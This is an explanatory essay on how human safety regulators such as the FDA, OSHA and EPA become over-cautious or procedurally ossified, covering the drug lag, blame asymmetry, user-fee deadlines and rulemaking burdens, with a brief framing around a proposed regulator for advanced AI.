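# Over-caution and procedural ossification in safety regulators

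## What it means for a safety regulator to become too cautious

A safety regulator is a public body with legal power to set safety rules for an activity, to license it, or both. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and food additives may go on sale, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed civilian reactors since 1975. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits hazards at work, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pollution, pesticides and industrial chemicals. People mostly fear that regulators will let harm through, but regulators can also fail by refusing too much or by becoming too slow to grant approvals or protect the public.

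This old problem now applies to artificial intelligence. An AI guardian here means a national or international body with authority to permit, limit or stop advanced AI to prevent catastrophe. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes one way to give a regulator such authority, through approval regulation of the most capable AI models. A sceptic who accepts the danger may still worry that the guardian would come to obstruct everything, until developers bypassed it or a government abolished it. That worry covers several kinds of failure with different causes.

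### Rules and licences

Rulemaking is how an agency writes binding general rules. An American agency usually publishes a proposal, invites the public to comment, answers the comments and issues a final rule, which opponents may then challenge in court. Under a licensing system, nobody may carry on an activity until the regulator approves it. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute that governs how federal agencies act, defines both terms slightly more broadly. In the National Archives' text of the Act, rulemaking includes repealing a rule, and licensing includes suspending or revoking a licence.

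The two powers put the burden of proof on different people. In formal hearings under the Administrative Procedure Act, "the proponent of a rule or order has the burden of proof", unless another statute provides otherwise. The proponent of a new rule is normally the agency, while the proponent of a licence is the applicant. The NRC's *Burden of proof* rule accordingly puts the burden on applicants unless the presiding officer orders otherwise.

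The U.S. dispute over benzene was about what a regulator must show before it tightens a limit. Benzene is in motor fuel and many solvents, and at high exposures it causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1, although it had not found that exposure at 10 ppm had ever caused leukaemia. Its policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe, set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go, and leave employers to prove that a higher level was harmless. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens's lead opinion required OSHA to show first that existing workplaces more likely than not posed a "significant risk", but it did not require anything near scientific certainty.

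Huber (1983) observed in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* that the same ruling would have been extraordinary for a licensing agency. The FDA can reject a food additive because its maker has not proved it safe, without having to show that it is dangerous. Many products cannot be shown to be either safe or hazardous, and licensing keeps them off the market even though rulemaking would leave them alone.

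Licensing also makes the applicant pay for the tests. Huber imagined a pesticide that needs $20 million of tests before the EPA will license it. If its maker expects to earn only $19 million, the company never applies, even if the pesticide is perfectly safe, and the regulator never records a refusal. Licensing statutes also seldom tell the agency to consider costs, whereas statutes on rulemaking usually do. For example, OSHA's limit on cotton dust, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1981, left an expected 15 percent of textile workers with byssinosis, a lung disease, because a tighter limit would have threatened the industry. Huber was arguing for looser control of new technology, which he believed was "almost uniformly safer" than what it replaces. He supported this with examples rather than data, but his account of the legal asymmetry does not depend on it.

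### Two errors and a standard for judging them

A regulator can err by permitting something it should have refused (a wrongful approval) or by refusing or delaying something it should have permitted (a wrongful refusal). Delay counts as a wrongful refusal because later approval doesn't help a patient who has died waiting for a good drug. Any regulator that decides under uncertainty will make both errors, and with the same evidence it can usually make fewer of one only by making more of the other. A list of wrongful refusals is therefore not enough to show that an agency is too cautious.

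Over-caution means demanding more evidence or protection than the harms and benefits at stake justify, counting the harm done by delay. In *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?*, Mendeloff (1981) shows how one might test for it, using estimates of what several OSHA standards cost per cancer death averted: $20.2 million for arsenic, $18.9 million for benzene, $3.5 million for acrylonitrile (an ingredient of plastics) and less than $200,000 for asbestos. Studies of the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs put the value of preventing one accidental death between $200,000 and $5 million. By this measure, the asbestos standard was well worth its cost, while the arsenic standard, at about four times the top of that range, looks hard to defend.

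The acrylonitrile figure is an average over the whole cut from 20 ppm to 2, and each further reduction costs more than the one before. Mendeloff guessed that the last step, from 3 ppm to 2, cost at least twice the average, or more than $7 million per death prevented. Someone who values preventing a death at $3.5 million should want a limit on acrylonitrile, but one less strict than 2 ppm. So a claim that a regulator is too cautious has to be about the last increment of strictness. It also depends on contested values, with the top of that range twenty-five times the bottom, and on very uncertain cost estimates.

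Sunstein (2003) argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that regulators often have no safer course to choose. The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk, and requires regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. But inaction and strict regulation both create risks, so the principle, taken literally, forbids every option. In practice, regulators get around this by ignoring some of the risks. Huber pointed out, for example, that the FDA could not lawfully approve the sweetener aspartame on the ground that it was safer than saccharin, which was already on sale. The agency had to decide whether aspartame was safe enough on its own.

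Over-caution concerns how much a regulator demands, whereas procedural ossification is the buildup of steps in its decision-making until it can act, in either direction, only slowly and at great cost. The law professor Thomas McGarity did the most to popularize the term in discussions of American rulemaking. In a regulatory ratchet, a regulator adds safety requirements after incidents or new findings and seldom removes them. Critics of nuclear regulation often describe ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") as a ratchet. It is the principle that operators should reduce radiation doses below the legal limit as far as is reasonable. Blanket obstruction is the end state in which a regulator refuses or stalls nearly every application, whatever its merits. Circumvention means carrying on the regulated activity outside the regulator's authority, lawfully or not.

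None of these implies the next. A ratchet can tighten a lax standard until it is about right, and an over-cautious agency may still approve a lot of what it reviews.

### Strictness and slowness

Strictness and slowness, in particular, can occur separately. In the table, "threshold" means how much assurance of safety a regulator demands before an activity may begin or continue, and "procedure" means the steps the regulator must take to decide.

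| | Fast procedure | Slow procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict threshold** | OSHA's emergency benzene limit of 1 ppm, issued in 1977 within weeks of a new study | The FDA's review of aspartame, which took ten years |
| **Lax threshold** | OSHA's first benzene limit of 10 ppm, taken over from a voluntary standard in 1971 | The EPA's handling of existing chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 |

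OSHA's limits on benzene provide the examples for both of the fast cells. Congress had let OSHA adopt existing consensus standards without the usual rulemaking, and in 1971 OSHA adopted a 10 ppm limit for benzene that a private standards body had set in 1969. In 1974 the government's research institute for workplace safety still considered this limit low enough to prevent blood diseases other than cancer. Then in April 1977 the institute sent OSHA an interim report on two Ohio plants, where workers exposed in the 1940s had developed leukaemia at at least five times the expected rate. OSHA ordered an emergency limit of 1 ppm to start on 21 May, but a federal appeals court stopped it on 19 May.

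Acting quickly had a drawback here, since the report had wrongly suggested that exposures in the plants were generally below 15 ppm. Yet OSHA set the limit at 1 ppm again in 1987, this time with a finding of significant risk, so a strict decision is not necessarily over-cautious, even if it is made hastily.

The EPA's cell is the oddest of the four. The 1976 act gave the agency authority over some 55,000 chemicals already in use. By 1981, according to Mendeloff, it had made rules for asbestos, PCBs (a family of industrial chemicals) and chlorofluorocarbons. A committee had named 42 priorities for testing, and the EPA had dealt with three of them, though it was supposed to answer each within a year. The threshold counts as lax because manufacturers could keep selling an existing chemical without proving anything about it. But the law's requirements for ordering tests were rigorous, and industry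 representatives blamed them for limiting the EPA to two or three test rules a year.

### The same delay with opposite effects

Delay blocks an activity that needs a license, but it leaves people unprotected from one that stays legal until a rule restricts it. Americans could not buy aspartame while the FDA deliberated, but they could go on buying the chemicals that the EPA was considering. The same extra burden, such as another round of scientific review, therefore makes a licensing agency stricter in effect and a rulemaking agency weaker.

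Delay also hurts a company waiting for a licence, which loses sales while its patent runs down, but benefits a company facing a new rule, which saves the cost of compliance for as long as the rule is pending. Huber noted that this "may mean forever" if the company has a good litigator. In his summary, paralysis under the American division of labour keeps out new risks and leaves old ones in place.

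People who call an agency too strict and people who call it too weak can both be right, and Mendeloff thought they often were. OSHA typically looked for the strictest standard that would survive in court. Strict standards needed more evidence and drew more lawsuits, so OSHA issued few of them and left other hazards unregulated. The EPA had a similar difficulty with vinyl chloride, a raw material for plastics. The Clean Air Act required it to protect health "with an ample margin of safety", regardless of cost, which for a carcinogen might have meant closing the industry. The agency was reluctant either to do that or to flout the statute, so it put off a standard for almost three years after learning that vinyl chloride causes cancer in people.

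Mendeloff proposed regulating more substances less strictly, with five standards a year that each halve exposure instead of one that cuts it by 95 percent. He acknowledged that his conceptual argument was much stronger than his evidence. He also blamed ordinary start-up troubles and a shortage of good staff.

The distinction between licensing and rulemaking has exceptions. Repealing a rule also takes rulemaking, so an ossified agency may be stuck with an old rule that is too strict. When a licensing agency wants to revoke a licence, the activity is already under way, so delay favours the licensee. And sometimes a regulator must write a new rule before it can judge a new kind of application, so slow rulemaking blocks the activity. Still, the first question about an AI guardian is which power it would hold, because ossification would make a guardian with licensing power block development, while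 one that could only write rules would fall behind the developers.

### When a failure is a decay

A regulator has decayed only if it has become worse by the standard of its own mission. An agency that was strict from its founding has not decayed, however much harm its strictness does. Huber traced much of the severity of licensing to Congress, which loses little political support by excluding new products because the consumers who lose out never learn what they have lost. If that is right, an agency that refuses new products on those terms is doing what Congress asked, and the fault lies in the statute.

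A regulator is not becoming too cautious when it tightens a limit because the evidence has changed. In 1974 the workplace-safety institute declined to recommend a lower benzene limit. Two years later, after more studies, it called the link to leukaemia conclusive and urged the lowest limit possible. Someone who read only the two recommendations would think the institute had grown more timid.

The best-known general version of the idea that agencies decay as they age comes from the economist Anthony Downs. In *Inside Bureaucracy*, Downs (1967) set out to explain how large organisations behave when no market puts a price on their output. He assumed that officials act in their own interest at least part of the time, and sorted them by what they want. Zealots serve a narrow cause. Climbers want power, income and prestige. Conservers want to keep what they have, so they distrust change. Zealots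 often found a bureau, and climbers join while it is growing. Once growth slows, promotions become scarcer, climbers look elsewhere, and many of those who remain become conservers.

Three years earlier, in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) had said he expected ageing bureaus to write increasingly extensive rules, become harder to change, widen their scope, and shift their goals from doing their job well to maintaining themselves. He also expected that they would rarely disappear. Only the shift in goals is decay in the sense above. Downs thought inertia was a rational response to the cost of changing a large organisation's habits, and extensive rules a rational response to its problems of decision-making and communication. He also expected older bureaus to become more efficient, though people who cite him as predicting simple decline tend to omit this.

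Downs's account of conservers only partly explains over-caution. Conservers prefer the status quo, which means no new rules in a rulemaking agency and no new products in a licensing agency, so the same temperament makes the first lax and the second obstructive. For rigidity to become a habit of refusal, officials need some further reason to fear approving more than refusing, such as an unequal risk of blame. Downs was also offering hypotheses about bureaus in general, including the Catholic Church and the Chinese Communist army, rather than findings about safety regulators.

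In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein published an older life-cycle theory that ended in capture, where a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Capture usually leads to wrongful approvals, whereas over-caution usually leads to wrongful refusals. The two can look alike from outside when established firms welcome strict licensing because it keeps competitors out, so one must ask whether the refusals protect the public or those firms.

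## Why refusing can be safer for a regulator than approving

The usual explanation for over-caution is that officials take more blame for a wrongful approval than for a wrongful refusal. Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for about 15 years, set out the reasoning in *Drug Kingpin*, a 2010 book review in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, everyone can see the victims. Reporters and patient groups attack the agency, Congress investigates, and the officials responsible may lose their careers. If the FDA refuses or delays a good drug, some patients die of a disease they already had. Their families seldom learn that the drug could have saved them, so few people complain. An official in doubt therefore has a strong reason to refuse approval or ask for another trial.

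*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, which is critical of the agency, retells Miller's story about his supervisor, who agreed that the evidence for a certain drug was compelling but refused to sign the approval because of "how bad it will look" if anything went wrong after so quick a decision. Miller's example of the opposite error was the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which prevented influenza but temporarily paralysed a small number of people. The press and Congress attacked the officials who had allowed it. Nobody can name the people who die waiting for a drug to be approved, but in *Deadly Overcaution* the Competitive Enterprise Institute asks how many there were whenever the FDA announces that a new drug will save lives.

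### A model of blame

Suppose that a product does harm *H* with probability *p*, and otherwise brings a benefit *B*. The expected net benefit of approving it is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*. Society therefore gains on average if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Now suppose that the official who decides weighs blamed harm *a* times as heavily as lost benefit. The official compares (1 − *p*)*B* with *apH*, and approves only if

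*p* < *B* / (*B* + *aH*).

Let *B* be 100, *H* be 900 and *a* be 10. Society gains from any product with a risk below 100/1,000, or 10 percent, but the official approves only those below 100/9,100, or about 1.1 percent. A product with a 5 percent risk has an expected net benefit of 95 − 45 = 50. The official, who multiplies the harm by 10, values it at 95 − 450 = −355 and refuses it.

The bias does more damage when more products fall between the two thresholds. If nearly all products are either very safe or very dangerous, even a large *a* does little damage, because a biased official and an unbiased one will almost always make the same decision.

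Over-caution is also hard to prove because, in this model, an official with an *a* of 10 who expects a harm of 900 behaves exactly like an unbiased official who expects a harm of 9,000. Without an independent estimate of the harm, an agency's strictness is therefore not evidence that blame is distorting its decisions.

Sometimes the harm is enormous. If *H* rises to 1,000,000 and *B* stays at 100, the correct threshold falls to about one in 10,000, and the product with a 5 percent risk has an expected net benefit of roughly −50,000. Few tests could show that a risk is below one in 10,000, so a regulator might have to reject every application it received, and it would be right to do so even though it would look obstructive.

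This argument justifies strictness only when *H* is much larger than *B*. *B* has to include any harm that the product would prevent, so if a vaccine could stop a catastrophe as large as the one it might cause, the threshold goes back up to 50 percent. There also has to be some evidence for *H*, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe large enough to justify refusing anything. Without that evidence, the argument runs into Sunstein's objection that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option.

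Blame might even make officials too lax about catastrophes, because an official has only one career to lose and so blame cannot keep growing in proportion to the harm. Suppose it stops growing at 9,000, the value of *aH* in the first example. An official facing a possible harm of 1,000,000 would still accept risks of up to 1.1 percent, about 110 times the correct threshold. Whether real officials behave like this is an open question, but the blame argument gives no general reason to expect too much caution when the stakes are highest.

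### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

People have tested the argument most thoroughly in drug approval. From 1938, American manufacturers had to satisfy the FDA that a new drug was safe, and the agency had a limited time to object. Under those rules an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, declined to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries that had allowed it.

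Meanwhile, Senator Estes Kefauver was trying to reform drug regulation, mainly because he thought companies were charging high prices for drugs that didn't work. His bill was failing when his subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post, according to Asterisk's *Reputation FDA's Version*, a former FDA employee's review of the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency. The Post published the story in July 1962, President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the bill in October. The new law required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, gave the FDA control over trials in people, and removed the time limit on its decisions.

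Kelsey became a national heroine for refusing to approve thalidomide, and Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette, in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), that no event built the agency's reputation more vividly. But the benefits of a correct refusal are normally as invisible as the harms of a wrongful one. Americans could see what Kelsey had spared them only because other countries had approved the drug. Critics of the FDA soon began making the same kind of comparison with other countries to show the harm its refusals did.

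### What the stricter law cost

Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, compared the two countries from 1962 to 1971 and found that nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States, a gap called the "drug lag". According to the Cato Institute's 1979 article *Rx*, the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, although new ones kept appearing in Britain. Wardell also estimated, according to Econlib, that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe alternatives during five years in which Britons had nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping drug, and Americans did not.

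Some of the missing drugs may not have been worth having, so a lag isn't necessarily a loss. To find out whether they were, the economist Sam Peltzman first estimated how many drugs the new law had kept off the market, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962, in which the number of new drugs depended on how many prescriptions Americans filled, how much they spent on doctors and how many drugs they already had. For the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before) a year, but the actual average was 16. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

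Peltzman then asked whether the missing drugs had been any good. He assumed that buyers learn within about four years whether a drug works. If many of the drugs sold before 1962 had been useless, their sales should have fallen as people found out, but they hardly did. The new drugs of 1960 to 1962 had 8.3 percent of their markets a year after they came out, and the same share three years later. He put the lost benefit from missing drugs at $300 million to $400 million a year, and the cost of weaker price competition at another $50 million. Even on pessimistic assumptions about how doctors prescribed, the law saved patients only $100 million to $150 million on useless drugs, and he thought the true figure was less than half that. Overall, the law was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on prescriptions.

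The weak point is the assumption that patients and doctors learn from experience whether a drug works. Many patients recover without treatment, and others feel better because they have taken something, so neither they nor their doctors can easily tell whether the drug helped. A drug may therefore sell steadily only because people still wrongly believe it works. This difficulty is the reason to require controlled trials.

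Peltzman checked his finding against the judgement of experts, with mixed results. Hospitals and state welfare programmes did not seem to prefer drugs introduced after 1962 to earlier ones. But in the American Medical Association's evaluations, he found doubts about the effectiveness or value for money of 16 out of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 and 9 out of 94 from 1964 to 1970, about half the proportion. Peltzman argued that waste, as a fraction of the drugs' total benefit, was about the same in both periods, and concluded that "an arbitrary marketing quota" would have had much the same effect as the law. That conclusion seems too harsh given his own figures. He also left safety to a companion study, so his figures exclude the value of preventing another thalidomide, though he reported that counting unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs made the law look worse.

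Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that the first step of Peltzman's method attributed the effects of any other changes to the law. Researchers might have already made the easy discoveries in the 1950s, thalidomide might have frightened doctors and companies even if Congress had not acted, and advances in toxicology had made testing more expensive.

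Grabowski and his co-authors used Britain as a control. Britain had the same science and had suffered from thalidomide directly, but it did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They calculated that regulation had multiplied the average cost of a new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. They meant this to be an underestimate. They attributed the whole British decline to causes other than regulation, even though British rules had also tightened and British firms had to satisfy the FDA to sell in America.

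Peltzman was therefore right that the law greatly reduced the flow of new drugs, though he probably overstated its effect by attributing the entire fall to it. Whether the law's benefits justified the loss of new drugs is less certain.

It is also unclear how much of the delay came from fear of blame. Congress had told the FDA to demand more evidence, and any agency that obeyed would have become slower. According to Grabowski and colleagues, the average approval took 7 months in 1962 and 27 months after 1967. The best evidence that officials added delay of their own comes from drugs for high blood pressure. After 1973, new managers in the FDA division responsible for these drugs helped clear the logjam without any change in the requirement to prove effectiveness. However, *The drug lag issue*, a review of studies from several countries, lists Sweden and Norway with the United States among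 the slowest to introduce new drugs. Hostile hearings in Congress do not obviously explain the delays in Sweden and Norway.

### Too strict for some diseases and too lax for others

Another test for over-caution is to work out how strict a regulator should be. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, did this for the statistical threshold in drug trials. By convention, a trial must be designed to give a useless drug only a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Statisticians took such figures from other industries, particularly manufacturing, and the threshold is the same for every disease.

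Montazerhodjat and Lo looked for the threshold and trial size that would minimize the expected harm to patients. They set the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects at 0.07 for every drug, on a scale where 1 is death, based on national data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. They set the harm of rejecting an effective drug equal to the severity of the disease, which they calculated by adding its annual deaths to a measure of the disability it causes and dividing the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. They also counted the harm to patients in the trial and the harm from delay while it ran, and assumed that each drug had an even chance of working.

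| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | The usual 2.5% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | far too strict |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | far too strict |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | too strict |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | slightly too strict |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | too lax |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | too lax |

The usual threshold for approving a drug was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases examined and too lax for the other five, including the three most common. The final version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gave optimal thresholds of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

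The exact numbers are not very reliable. A highly toxic cancer drug does more harm than the average medical treatment, so its threshold should be lower than the table suggests. The count of 20 to 5 also comes from a list of leading causes of death. If the list had included milder diseases, the usual threshold would have looked too lax more often.

The pattern is more informative, because the blame model predicts that officials will be too strict for every disease. A single convention for all diseases will be too strict for the deadliest and too lax for the mildest, even if the officials who apply it have no fear of blame. A looser threshold also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller trial. For diabetes, the best trial had 2,387 patients in each group, compared with 1,345 in a conventional trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting an effective drug. When millions of people have a disease, reducing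 the chance of a wrong decision can justify a larger trial.

### When delay began to cost the agency too

Carpenter's history, *Reputation and Power* (2010), gives a fuller account of what officials fear. It argues that the FDA depends on its reputation with several audiences, including Congress, scientists, drug companies and patients. They variously judge whether it makes the right decisions, has the necessary expertise, follows proper procedure and shows compassion. On this view, the model's *a* varies with who is watching the regulator and which errors they can see.

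A regulator can also be attacked for delay, as the FDA was in the 1980s, when people dying of AIDS and cancer organised, demanded faster access to drugs and accused the agency of indifference. They were identifiable victims of delay, and they were still alive to complain. Carpenter thought that this attack on the FDA's compassion moved it far more than economists' complaints about the drug lag had. The agency let patients with no alternative take experimental drugs, and it began to approve some drugs on fewer trials or on surrogate endpoints, which are early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, that researchers expect to predict a real benefit.

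Miller did not accept that the agency had become more permissive. In *Drug Kingpin* he pointed out that over the previous 20 years companies had run more and longer trials with more patients, and that the cost of developing a drug had risen sharply. But those trends may have other causes. For example, a new drug is harder to test when decent treatments already exist, because it has less room to improve on them.

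Congress also gave the FDA a direct reason to hurry. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay a fee with each application, and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers. In exchange, the agency agreed to decide nine out of ten applications on time, which meant within six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others. The 12-month limit fell to ten months after 1997. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

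In the model, a penalty *D* for failing to approve raises the official's threshold to (*B* + *D*)/(*B* + *aH*). With the original numbers, a penalty of 810 raises it from 1.1 percent to the correct 10 percent. But the same penalty is wrong for other products. If the benefit is 10 instead of 100, the threshold should be 1.1 percent, but the penalty raises it to 9.1 percent. The actual fee system is even less precise, because it penalises lateness rather than refusal, so an official can avoid the penalty by refusing on time.

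Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the deadlines' effects in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, using data on 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Approvals clustered just before the deadline. Once the six-month deadline was in force, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, a peak that had not existed before.

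They then followed 337 drugs from the deadline era to see which later had safety problems. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, were 3.27 times those for drugs approved at other times. The odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Carpenter and his co-authors suspected that reviewers were cutting short the final discussions about warnings and risk management.

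The more doubtful drugs may have taken longer to review, which would put their approvals near the deadline. FDA staff disputed Carpenter's earlier work on the subject. The comparison covers only drugs from the deadline era, so it does not show that drugs in general became less safe after 1992. Carpenter and colleagues also allowed that the deadlines might still do more good than harm. Even so, the bunching is hard to explain except as a response to the deadlines, and the later safety problems are what one would expect if some of those decisions were rushed.

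### What the extra speed cost

The drug lag was still large just before the fees began, but it eventually disappeared. *The drug lag* (1989) records that between 1977 and 1987 Britain was first with 114 new drugs and the United States with 41. The former employee writing in Asterisk reports that in recent years the FDA has been the fastest drug regulator in the world, and credits the fees, which helped the agency more than double its staff between 2008 and 2019. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when everyone could see the harm done by delay, its reviewers worked around the clock and authorised vaccines in record time. Over-caution, or at least the slowness that critics took for it, can therefore be reversed, and Congress did so without abolishing the agency or dropping the requirement to prove that drugs work.

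One consequence was a series of approvals that many people think were mistakes. In 2004 the FDA was slow to act on evidence that Vioxx, a popular painkiller, caused heart attacks and strokes. The proportion of Americans who thought the agency did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 36 percent in 2006. In 2016 the head of its drug centre overruled her staff to approve Exondys, for a muscle-wasting disease, on limited evidence that it helped. The agency later gave accelerated approval, which relies on surrogate endpoints, to the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA Interactions with Industry Under Scrutiny* describes a congressional investigation of that decision, which the FDA made despite questionable evidence of benefit and opposition from some of its own units. Aduhelm's maker had planned to charge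 $56,000 a year for the drug.

These cases don't show that the FDA became too lax overall. For a fatal disease with no good treatment, Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculations imply that a sensible regulator would approve quite a few drugs that turn out not to work. The FDA's reliance on fees from the companies it regulates is a separate problem, because it gives people a reason to distrust even the agency's correct decisions.

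Both complaints were still being made in 2026. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a campaign group, calls the FDA "far too rigid" in *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026), partly because the agency usually refuses the drug when it disagrees with its scientific advisers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If advisers favour 80 drugs out of 100, and the agency overrules a tenth of their recommendations in each direction, it will refuse eight drugs they favoured and approve two they opposed. In *Innovation Politics at the FDA* (2026), the law professor Daniel Aaron sees the opposite bias, arguing that drug companies are so central to developing medicines that anyone who challenges them can look like an enemy of patients.

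The FDA's standards of evidence are also changing. It has issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence to estimate the chance that a treatment works. According to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), the agency had offered such guidance for medical devices since 2010, but not for drugs. According to Asterisk, the agency has lost an estimated 15 percent of its employees to staff cuts, along with many of its most experienced leaders. Its political appointees have also been overruling the remaining staff. The FDA became faster largely by hiring more reviewers, so losing staff could slow it down again even if no one there becomes more cautious.

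## How procedure slows the making of rules

An agency that writes general rules can also slow down without anyone in it becoming more cautious. According to the ossification thesis, courts, presidents and Congress have added so many steps to American rulemaking since the 1960s that agencies struggle to make important rules. According to *Demystifying Deossification* (Seidenfeld, 1997), E. Donald Elliott, a law professor who served as the EPA's general counsel, seems to have been the first to use the word "ossification" for this, at a Duke University symposium in November 1990. *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (McGarity, 1992) gave the first full account of the problem. McGarity attributes the word to Elliott, though people often credit McGarity with it.

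### The procedure of 1946 and what came after

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires little of an agency that wants to write a rule. The agency publishes a notice, which need only give its legal authority and describe the proposed rule or the issues involved. After considering public comments, it issues the rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. A court may set the rule aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. This process let an agency settle a question once for a whole industry, whereas many older regulators had to argue the same question again in every case.

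Courts added the first layer of procedure. In 1967 the Supreme Court let companies challenge a rule before it was enforced against them. Lower courts then read new duties into the 1946 Act (Bagley 2019, *The Procedure Fetish*). Agencies had to disclose the evidence behind a proposal, answer every important comment, and start again if the final rule departed too far from the proposal. In 1978 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to stop inventing procedures, but judges could still demand thorough explanations. Under the "hard look" doctrine, which the Supreme Court summarised in 1983, a court strikes down a rule if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend, overlooked an important aspect of the problem, contradicted its own evidence or reached an utterly implausible conclusion.

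In *Justice Denied*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, McGarity (2013) described how this affects the work of agency staff. The "concise" statement now runs to hundreds of pages. Staff sort and answer thousands of comments, and McGarity had seen an agency ask for comments on its summary of the previous comments to make sure it had understood them. Nobody can predict which objection will impress a judge, so staff answer all the credible ones, "no matter how ridiculous they may appear to agency staff". According to Seidenfeld, Elliott (1992) argued in *Re-Inventing Rulemaking* that agencies had come to use the comment period mainly to build a record for the courts rather than to learn from the public.

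A simple calculation shows why a sensible agency would behave like this. Suppose it receives 100 technical comments, and each one it ignores has a 1 percent chance of giving a court a reason to strike down the rule. Answering a comment takes two working days, while losing in court delays the rule by three years, or about 750 working days. If staff ignore all 100 comments, the rule has only a 37 percent chance of surviving, and the expected delay is about 475 days. Answering them all takes 200 days, so the agency does that, even though most of the answers will be unnecessary. A company that wants to delay the rule can then add another 200 days by submitting 100 more comments.

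Presidents added a second layer of procedure. White House review of rules goes back to the 1960s, but it became much more demanding in 1981, when President Reagan ordered most agencies to get approval for major rules from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, before issuing them. President Clinton kept the system in 1993 but limited each review to 90 days. McGarity thought that the prospect of this review discouraged agencies from making rules more than anything else did. A slow review can give presidents who dislike regulation much of what they want without their having to defend the policy in public.

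To pass the review, an agency has to estimate the costs and benefits of its proposal and of numerous alternatives. For an important rule this takes at least one person-year of staff time, usually with several outside consultants, and can cost more than $1 million. Congress has added further requirements by statute:

| Year | Statute | What agency staff must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | National Environmental Policy Act | Write an environmental impact statement for actions that may significantly harm the environment |
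| 1980 | Regulatory Flexibility Act | Analyse the effect on small businesses and look for less burdensome alternatives |
| 1980 | Paperwork Reduction Act | Justify surveys and other requests for information to OIRA |
| 1995 | Unfunded Mandates Reform Act | Analyse costs and benefits if a rule may cost states or companies over $100 million, and consult state, local and tribal governments |
| 1996 | Small Business Regulatory Enforcement Fairness Act | Defend the small-business analysis in court and, at a few agencies, consult a panel of small businesses before proposing a rule |
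| 1996 | Congressional Review Act | Send rules to Congress, and wait 60 days before a major rule takes effect |
| 2000 | Information Quality Act | Answer petitions to correct the agency's data |

Work done to meet one requirement can also help opponents challenge a rule under another. For example, a company cannot sue directly over a poor cost-benefit analysis, but the analysis goes into the record, and a judge taking a hard look at the rule can use it to question the agency's reasoning. Staff therefore make the analysis more thorough than the White House alone would require. Seidenfeld noted that, for this reason, several scholars blamed the courts more than Congress or the president for slow rulemaking.

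McGarity's claim about ossification covers only "high stakes" rules, which start or greatly expand a programme or set a costly precedent, and which companies will spend heavily to fight. He accepted that rulemaking works reasonably well for routine matters, such as limits on pesticide residues, and for many rules with large economic effects. Figures on the speed of all rulemaking therefore do not settle whether he was right.

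### Regulating without rules

If rulemaking becomes too burdensome, an agency can make policy in other ways, and McGarity argued that agencies were turning to methods less open to the public. An agency with the power to bring individual cases can announce a general principle in one of them. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, rarely wrote rules unless Congress told it to, and instead set policy through enforcement. Companies then learn the standard only when the agency accuses one of them of breaking it, and most of the people affected have no chance to comment.

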